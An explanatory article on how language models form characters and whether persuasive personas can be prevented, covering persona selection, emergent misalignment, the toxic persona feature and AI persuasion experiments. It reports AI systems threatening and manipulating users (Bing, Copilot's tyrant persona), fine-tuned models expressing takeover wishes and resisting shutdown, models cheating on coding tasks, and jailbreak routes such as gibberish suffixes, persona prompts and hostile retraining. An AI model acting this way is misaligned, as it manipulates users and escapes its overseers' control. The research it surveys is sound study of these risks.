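# Can language models be kept from producing persuasive personas?

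## How a text predictor becomes a chatbot, and what "prevented" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, but their users talk to something with a name, a manner and apparent opinions. Some users change their minds, their spending or their plans afterwards. The companies that make these chatbots can write instructions for the character, train it differently, add filters or withdraw it from the market. Whether any of these measures can prevent persuasive characters depends partly on how the models work and partly on what "prevent" means.

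### Predicting the next word

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An essay by ChatGPT is this one step repeated, as Wolfram (2023) explains in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*

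Suppose the text so far is "The customer asked whether the fund was safe. The adviser said it was", and only four words could come next. The percentages below are illustrative. The right-hand column shows how they might change if the text had opened with an extra sentence, "The adviser earned a commission on every sale."

| Next word | Original text | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| not | 40% | 5% |
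| fairly | 30% | 30% |
| completely | 20% | 55% |
| hard (as in "hard to say") | 10% | 10% |

The model is the same in both columns. One extra sentence made a different sort of adviser likely, and the words followed.

A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks lower-ranked words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the original column becomes roughly 53, 30, 13 and 3 per cent, so "completely" is less likely but still possible. Wolfram notes that always taking the top word tends to give flat, repetitive prose, so some randomness is useful. But randomness also means that the same prompt can produce the careful adviser on one run and the salesman on the next, so a single good answer proves very little about what the model will do on other runs.

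The probabilities come from training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the answers are largely random. Each round then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, 175 billion of them in the version Wolfram describes) to make the right continuation more probable. Counting phrases would not work, because 40,000 common words can form 60 trillion three-word sequences, and a crawl of the web contains only a few hundred billion words. The model has to estimate probabilities for sequences that nobody has ever written. Deleting one manipulative speech from the training text would therefore not remove the model's ability to write something similar.

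### From base model to product

Developers call this first stage pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model makes a poor chatbot. If asked for the capital of France, it might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of questions are common on the web. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives this example and describes a fix, which is to write "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, so that the most likely continuation is an answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stress in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model prompted this way is still a predictor, since the prompt only changes which continuations are probable.

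Post-training then builds the habit into the parameters. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a model on example chats that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank replies, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make highly ranked kinds of reply more likely. The resulting character is the Assistant, the default persona of a chat model.

Once the model is running, everything else that shapes the character arrives as text. The provider places a system prompt before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. ChatGPT's first one began by describing "Assistant" as a model trained by OpenAI. In January 2023 the company changed the opening to "You are ChatGPT", which gave the character a name. After the system prompt comes the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. These count as evidence about who is speaking,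 so one flattering reply makes another more likely, and over a long session the character can move away from its default (persona drift). Products with a memory feature also insert notes from past sessions.

The last component is the content filter, a separate classifier that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. It belongs to the system rather than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, web access and other software.

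| Stage | What happens there | Fix that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction on a huge body of text sets the parameters | Different training text |
| Post-training | Example dialogues and rewards adjust the parameters | Retraining the default character |
| System prompt | The provider's instructions enter the context | New instructions |
| History and memory | Earlier turns and saved notes enter the context | Shorter sessions, limits on memory |
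| Computing each token | The parameters turn the context into probabilities | Activation steering, which alters the model's internal state as it runs |
| Content filter | A classifier checks inputs or outputs | Blocking, replacing or rerouting messages |
| Release | The provider offers the product | Withdrawal of a model or feature |

Who can get around a fix depends on where it acts. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters. Anyone who downloads one gets the results of pretraining and post-training but nothing below them in the table, because the provider's system prompt and filter stay on the provider's servers. On a hosted service all the layers can work together, and developers increasingly rely on this. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, which means using several safeguards at different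 stages so that the failure of one does less damage.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A persona is a character expressed in a model's text, with stable traits, a voice and apparent aims. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model many personas and that post-training selects and refines one, a view they call the persona selection model. A persuasive persona changes what users believe or do through argument, warmth or the relationship it builds. This definition covers both a patient maths tutor and a companion bot that talks a lonely man out of seeing his friends.

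The standard attempt to separate such cases is *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind. They treat persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, unlike coercion (a threat, say), and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is a special case of manipulation. Playing on someone's guilt, for example, can be manipulative without creating any false beliefs.

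These definitions concern the output and its likely effect, so an evaluator can use them to classify an AI's reply without first deciding whether a language model intends anything. Several of the philosophers El-Sayed and colleagues draw on, however, define manipulation as intentional.

The process of manipulation harms people even when it fails to influence them, because it bypasses their judgement. Rational persuasion doesn't harm people in this way, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, someone might follow good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, and the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient. Banning only manipulation would therefore leave some harmful persuasion in place, but banning all persuasion would also rule out things people want, such as coaching or help with losing weight.

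El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach might cite the medical evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Warmth is even harder to classify. They rate trust and rapport as an intermediate risk, below deception, because people listen more readily to good arguments from a source they trust. Yet they also hold that a chatbot's friendliness always carries a risk of deception, because AI systems have no emotions and form no bonds. But Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic, think it plausible, though highly uncertain, that AI systems have conscious experiences.

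Stopping a model from using manipulative tactics may not make it much less persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and had it talk to members of the public. In some conversations, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. When the topic was public policy, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained such a tactic with these instructions, and 8.8 per cent did without them. In both cases, the model shifted beliefs more than static information cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On financial questions, however, it was more effective on one measure when told to use manipulative tactics.

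### Three meanings of "prevented"

A company that says it has prevented a persuasive persona could mean that the model *cannot* produce one, does not produce one *by default*, or *never* produces one under any input.

"Cannot" means the model's parameters lack the ability to produce the persona, so no prompt will bring it out, even with every filter switched off. "By default" means the persona doesn't appear in ordinary use, such as when someone wants help with a cover letter or mentions a bad day. "Never" means it doesn't appear for any input, including those from people working hard to break the product. A product could satisfy "never" even if the model has the ability, provided that something reliably stops the persona from reaching the user. "Cannot" therefore implies "never", and "never" implies "by default", but the reverse implications don't hold. Most of the confusion about whether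 a company has "fixed" a chatbot comes from inferring a stronger claim from a weaker one.

Evidence about defaults comes from sampling conversations, which can't rule out rare cases. If testers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. On a service with a million conversations a day, that would be about 3,000 cases. The bound also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap" between results in testing and behaviour in use.

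Results also depend on what the testers asked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This is good evidence about direct requests for extreme material, but little evidence about a warm, flattering companion that nobody requested. The 8.8 per cent figure from Akbulut and colleagues is not a default rate either, because the model in that condition had a covert goal to pursue.

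A single counterexample disproves the claim that a model will never produce a persuasive persona. In February 2024, a Reddit user found that a question about the name "SupremacyAGI" made Microsoft's Copilot act as a tyrant that demanded worship and threatened users with torture. Microsoft patched the problem within days, but it remained unclear how many other prompts would have worked. Ordinary testing would miss some of the inputs that work. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which a computer search found strings of near-gibberish that made open-weight models comply with harmful requests they had been trained to refuse.

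A model's refusal to persuade is not evidence that it cannot. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* tested a version of GPT-4o after a small amount of hostile retraining and found that it almost never refused to persuade, even on subjects like human trafficking. So little retraining is unlikely to have taught the model to persuade from scratch. More likely, the model already had the ability, and the retraining mostly removed its habit of refusing.

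### What counts as usefulness

Prevention is easy if usefulness doesn't matter, since a model that outputs nothing can't persuade anyone. A fix can make a model less useful in several measurable ways, and it can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Benchmark scores are the most common measure of whether a fix has damaged a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Leading models now score over 90 per cent on MMLU, a collection of undergraduate-level exam questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A falling score indicates damage to knowledge or reasoning. Benchmarks barely measure tone, so a fix could leave every score unchanged and still make the chatbot unpleasant to talk to. Accuracy is broader and includes how many of the claims in a free-form answer are true, and whether the model keeps to a correct answer when a user disagrees.

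Over-refusal is the rate at which a model declines or waters down harmless requests. Requests for persuasive writing are especially prone to it because so many of them are harmless, such as a charity's request for an appeal letter or a teenager's for help talking her parents into a later curfew.

Prevention could also affect fiction and role-play that users request. A novelist may need a con man whose patter would work on the reader, and a trainee negotiator may want a tough opponent. Writing these characters takes nearly the same ability as producing a dangerous persona, so how much of this use is lost depends heavily on the kind of prevention the provider wants. A model that avoids persuasive personas only by default can still write Iago on request, but one that is unable to produce them can't.

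User preference is the hardest measure to interpret. Testers ask people which of two answers they like better, or a company tracks whether customers come back. But developers also train models on this kind of judgement, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite research suggesting that such training can promote sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. A fix that makes a chatbot less flattering may therefore make it less popular but more accurate, so a drop in preference does not by itself show that the product got worse.

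## Why predicting text produces characters

In the example of the financial adviser, one extra sentence about commissions changed which word was likely to come next. A model can only make that adjustment if something in its parameters links the way people talk to the sort of people they are. Since 2022, several researchers have argued that a good predictor of human text will pick up such links, and that developers then make chatbots out of them. The argument has four steps:

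1. People write most text, and each of them writes with particular beliefs, aims and habits.
2. A program that works out who is writing can predict the next word better than one that doesn't.
3. Training on prediction therefore teaches a model to represent many kinds of people, including invented ones.
4. Post-training doesn't replace these characters. It brings one of them forward and refines it.

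*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued that predicting text involves inferring an author. That year, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of many characters, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied that idea to chatbots. *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) asked where the Assistant's particular traits come from. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues add the claim about post-training and collect evidence for the whole argument, but don't claim it is original.

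### Guessing who is writing

Andreas imagined an encyclopedia whose articles contradict each other. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both. Each article has a single author and lists ten statements that author believes. He generated 10,000 of these articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without any information about who wrote each one.

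To see why the author matters, suppose that A and B are the same size and don't overlap. Half of all the statements in the encyclopedia then come from A, so a predictor that knows only the overall frequencies will always give A a 50 per cent chance. But consider an article that opens with five statements from A. An A-believer always opens like that, a B-believer never does, and someone who believes everything does so once in 2⁵ = 32 articles. The odds are therefore 32 to 1 that the author is an A-believer, and the chance that the sixth statement also comes from A is

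(32/33 × 1) + (1/33 × 1/2) ≈ 98.5 per cent.

Training favours the predictor that gets to 98.5, and getting there means keeping track of the author, in effect if not in name.

The internal state of Andreas's network did contain information about the type of author. A simple classifier he fitted to that state at the fifth token identified the type in 98 per cent of new articles, which is about as good as possible. In the simplified version above, with one statement per token, the ceiling is 97.9 per cent, because someone who believes everything will occasionally look like a partisan. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for A-believers' articles, the network produced statements from A 89 per cent of the time.

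Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy. Holding that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints.

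Larger models track beliefs as well as moods. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first and that this was wrong. A model needs the same ability to write a convincing con man, because it has to keep what the victim believes separate from what is true.

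None of this was reliable in 2022. The same version of GPT-3 produced a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but whose mother always made it for them as a child. Andreas claims only that models *sometimes* infer partial, approximate versions of an author's beliefs and goals. He also concedes that automated processes generate some of the training text, which therefore has no author to infer. Inferring an author can't help predict that text, but it can still help with fiction, argument, advertising and conversation, the kinds of text that matter for persuasion.

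### One predictor, many characters

The network trained on the encyclopedia is not itself an A-believer or a B-believer. Shanahan and colleagues make the same point about language models by distinguishing the simulator (the base model plus the software that samples from it) from the simulacra (the characters in its text). The characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but on this account the simulator has none. So when a user gets a chatbot to make threats, the threats show that the training text contained people who make threats, not what the model is "really" like.

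Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot picks nothing, and just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then has the software regenerate the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. Characters work the same way. At the start of a conversation many characters fit the text so far, and each turn rules some of them out. (A model that writes hidden notes before answering could commit to an object, as Shanahan and colleagues point out. Many newer models do write such notes.)

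A conversation can lead a model to produce a manipulative character that its developer never designed. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, threatened users with blackmail and professed love for them. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to the characters in the training text. Fiction is full of rejected lovers and of rogue AIs that attack people to protect themselves, so a conversation that resembles one of these scenes is likely to lead the model to produce the matching character. They warn that naive or vulnerable users who believe the character's feelings are real can be emotionally manipulated.

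Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models. Commercial chatbots also go through post-training, but this leaves much of the character undefined. In a discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist argues that most of the notable qualities of existing assistants are either ones people chose early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or ones that arose as models filled in details nobody had specified.

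Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, then let the model finish the sentence. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeovers. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

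Marks and colleagues treat each example in post-training as a piece of evidence. Given an input x and an approved reply y, they ask what sort of character would say y in response to x. Training on the example then makes the Assistant more like that sort of character. In its strictest form, which they discuss but think somewhat too strong, this is Bayes' rule:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would reply y to x

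Suppose a model initially gives a 99 per cent chance that the Assistant is a decent programmer and a 1 per cent chance that it is a malicious one. The decent programmer accidentally leaves a security hole in 10 per cent of tasks, and the malicious one deliberately leaves a hole in 80 per cent. Each training example with a security hole then multiplies the odds of malice by eight. The chance that the programmer is malicious rises to 7.5 per cent after one example and 84 per cent after three. These numbers are made up, and in practice incompetence would explain many of the holes. But if training works anything like this, training on insecure code should also change how the model behaves outside coding, because malicious people do other malicious things.

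In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including expressions of a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

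*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 prompts likely to bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. All the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct sets didn't. A copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

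The misalignment can't be due only to fine-tuning undoing the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It started with a misalignment score of 7 per cent, from a few narrow problems, and training on bad advice made it broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test whether the models had picked up a malicious tone from thousands of written answers. They gave o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, a high score for wrong answers and a low one for right answers, without showing it any examples. Misalignment appeared again. Because a score carries much less information than a written answer, they suggest that training had drawn on something the model already represented. The written reasoning supports this. The original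 o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, whereas the retrained versions sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

Not all the examples involve malice. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. They also note that insecure code doesn't cause broad misalignment if the training prompts explicitly ask for it. Either result is hard to explain without something like an inferred speaker.

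The persona account explains why narrow training spreads, but it doesn't predict how far. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written text, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive, but not broadly malicious. The faults also varied with the dataset. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

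### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues also looked for the character inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks these down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as sarcasm. Wang and colleagues trained one on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text and compared its 2.1 million features before and after the bad fine-tuning. To see whether the model's behaviour changed, they then strengthened each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.

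Wang and colleagues named the feature with the largest effect the toxic persona feature. In pretraining text, it responds most to speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the badly fine-tuned models. The rise in this feature separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error across all the datasets they examined.

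This is the best evidence that bad fine-tuning brings out a character the model already had. If fine-tuning had created the malice from scratch, there would be no reason for the same feature to respond to villains in pretraining text. But the name "toxic persona" oversimplifies the finding, because the misaligned models look more like mixtures of unpleasant traits than like one villain. The ten features with the strongest effects also include several for sarcasm, one for understatement and one for scathing reviews. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts, but it didn't make its answers less factually accurate.

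The feature was also more sensitive than the behavioural tests. It rose noticeably when just 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. The tests detected misalignment only once the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. A chatbot can therefore move towards a different character before its answers show it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found another link to pretraining. From the activations that test questions produced in the pretrained model, before any post-training or bad fine-tuning, they could predict alignment scores on those questions after the bad fine-tuning. This suggests that pretraining partly determines which questions bring out the worst answers, which would help explain why emergent misalignment is so uneven.

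### Human habits in a machine's text

Chatbots sometimes describe themselves as human without being asked. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was managing a small vending business, promised to bring a customer's order itself and described its outfit, a navy blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to run code on its own MacBook Pro.

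Marks and colleagues argue that the model draws on the humans in its training text to predict how the Assistant would talk. The sugar example is weak evidence for this, because "our ancestors" is a stock phrase in popular science, and a model could repeat it without representing any speaker. The blazer example is stronger evidence, because the model added details that made sense only for a person standing in front of the customer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's expressions of panic while playing Pokémon are also useful evidence. They seemed to coincide with worse reasoning, so Google's training probably didn't reward them.

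Comparisons of models before and after post-training give more direct evidence. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the post-trained version, which suggests that the two share most of their features. In one study they cite, under 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. Many such features concern behaviour that is of little use in a base model, such as refusing requests or answering questions about the model's own emotions. Even the Assistant Axis, the internal direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters, already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans.

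These figures could overstate the continuity, as Marks and colleagues admit. Features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would miss some of the new ones. A few new features could also matter a great deal. Refusal is an example, since much of a commercial chatbot's safety depends on it.

### Whether anything lies behind the character

Even if the Assistant is a character, something other than the character might influence what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of views.

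| View | What the model is like | Where goals come from |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | An alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask | The model itself, which could in principle drop the mask |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between masks | Partly the characters, partly the way the mechanism chooses |
| Operating system | A neutral engine running a simulation | The characters only |

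The choice of view matters for prevention. If all the goals belong to characters, a developer can concentrate on giving the Assistant good ones. On the router view, this may not be enough. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model could learn to search through its characters for one that holds the user's attention. No character would need to have this goal, so a reviewer who checked each one for manipulative aims could find nothing wrong. This is a thought experiment, not a finding about any product.

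Model behavior outside the chat format counts against the stronger shoggoth views. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation. The model completed the text as if the request were a line in a computer file, much as a base model would. It didn't write a poem, and it showed no sign of some other agenda.

But another of their tests counts against the idea that a post-trained model is purely a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to give it. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to work out how to poison a city's water supply most harmfully. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words instead of replying as the Assistant. It continued with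 "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

They repeated the test with 50 variants, pairing each of five tasks that Claude had favoured in Anthropic's earlier tests with each of five it had disfavoured, and swapping which one was heads. Sonnet 4.5 gave the favoured outcome a substantially higher probability, whereas its base model usually stayed near 50 per cent. Since the tasks don't affect how a fair coin lands, post-training must have changed how the model predicts text even when the Assistant isn't speaking.

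All three views are consistent with this. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, including the simulated user. The same could happen with a router, since it runs on the same characters. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

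Post-training makes harmful text less likely, which may be enough to explain the coin flip, since "tails" leads towards harmful text. Marks and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when they gave it the start of instructions for producing anthrax, again outside a chat. If the disfavoured tasks were mostly harmful, a general tendency to avoid words that lead to harm could explain both results, without any goals behind the character. Repeating the coin flip with pairs of harmless tasks, one dull and one interesting, would help tell these explanations apart.

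### Characters nobody wrote, and goals nobody simulated

The character a model has internalised may differ from the one its developers described. A reader's reply to *the void* questions whether identity works the way the word "selection" suggests, with developers picking from a fixed set of characters. When asked, the Assistant says it would not resist being shut down, yet models have shown signs of resisting shutdown.

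The same reader asks how a model's picture of itself relates to its behaviour. In people, each shapes the other. In language models, this loop might operate during a conversation or only during training, or the self-description might not affect behaviour at all. This matters for persuasive personas because, if the loop operates during a conversation, a companion bot that describes itself as a user's only real friend could behave more like one with every message. If self-descriptions have no effect, training a chatbot to call itself honest won't make it honest. The reader proposes training a model to be Abraham Lincoln, whose character we know to be coherent, and seeing whether it has the same problems as an invented assistant. These ideas are reasonable but so far speculative.

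Marks and colleagues don't claim that the set of characters is fixed, and they want developers to add new kinds of AI character to the training text. They cite an experiment in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training text contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. It had built a new character from a description. This makes prevention harder, because even if a developer blocks every bad character in the training text, new ones can come from any combination of traits the model has learned.

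Reinforcement learning raises a more serious problem for the persona selection model. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, starting from random parameters and without any human games. Any goal-directed behaviour they have didn't come from a human character. Marks and colleagues say that post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they expect this to continue. More post-training may make a model less like its base model.

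The evidence on whether post-training teaches models anything fundamentally new is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Their impression is that personas remained just as good a guide to behaviour throughout 2025, but this is the intuition of researchers at one company rather than a measurement. The o3-mini experiment gives somewhat firmer support, since reinforcement learning led the model to talk about human-like personas, but it involved little training compared with a commercial model.

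The link to human characters will probably last longest in conversation. If it weakens at all, Marks and colleagues expect that to happen in jobs unlike anything in human writing, such as running hundreds of factories. Many people in the training text already comfort others or win arguments, so the easy way for a model to learn these skills is to reuse those characters. A weaker link wouldn't necessarily make chatbots less persuasive. With enough training on engagement, a model could find tactics that no human character uses, and users might find these harder to recognise.

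This argument gives good reason to think that the capacity for persuasive characters is a by-product of predicting human text well. A model that can continue a sales pitch or a love letter has most of what it needs to write one for a user, and a developer who removed that ability would also make the model worse at predicting such text. Some researchers have proposed predictors that don't imitate people at all. But which character appears when someone opens the app depends on training choices, including careless ones. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it broadly malicious. Wang and colleagues then brought its misalignment score down to 0.1 per cent with 120 examples of secure code.

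## What makes a persona persuasive

If a chatbot with a warm manner convinces someone to move their pension to a different fund, the person may have been persuaded by the warmth or by the figures the chatbot gave about fees. The developer can change the warmth by retraining the character or rewriting its instructions, but if the figures were what persuaded the person, a chatbot with no personality could have had much the same effect. For political opinions and short conversations, most of the experimental evidence suggests that the information a chatbot gives matters more than its manner.

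### Facts work better than stories

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

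In each conversation, the model followed one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences without judging them) rely more on a sympathetic manner than on evidence. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

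Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that included age, gender and politics.

Post-training for persuasion had a larger effect, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. The method that worked used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate thousands of successful conversations made no significant difference.

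A model's post-training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Using ten times as much computation in pretraining added about 1.6 points. Two releases of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training from OpenAI differed by 3.5 points.

The successful methods all produced more claims that a fact-checker could verify. Each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasiveness. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among models that had their developers' own post-training. The unexplained variation, which is larger in the full set of models, may reflect other influences, including manner.

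### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the claims were true, using an AI system with web search whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The instruction to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for the March 2025 release of GPT-4o. That release was already 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 release. Using the reward model made the open-weight models 2.2 points less accurate. Imitation training, which didn't make them more persuasive, made them 4.9 points more accurate.

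The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real evidence. This is a fairly weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, false claims weren't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute, whose staff led the work, offers a possible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?* A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

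A filter that removed false statements would therefore make a chatbot more accurate but probably not much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, using about 22 claims per conversation, of which around 30 per cent would be inaccurate. A perfect filter would leave about 15 claims, still nearly three times the average per conversation in the study.

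### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could beat a machine that relies on facts, since they might be better at reading the person they are talking to. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Nobody told the participants whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

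AI was more persuasive than humans in every comparison, moving opinions by about 13 points, while debaters moved them by 8.3, canvassers by 6.9 and crowd workers by 4.7. In 71 per cent of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or attentive listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by inviting the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also limited the AI's replies to human speed and length.

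| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

Coaching didn't make the debaters significantly more persuasive, although they used 54 per cent more checkable claims. That increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation. At the earlier rate of 0.3 points per claim, it would add about half a point, which is too little for the experiment to detect, so the result doesn't show that facts are unimportant.

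Slowing down the AI made a bigger difference. It used about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much it taught them both fell by about 12 points, but they rated it 7.5 points more human-like. If the AI persuaded people mainly by seeming human, this should have made the slower AI more persuasive.

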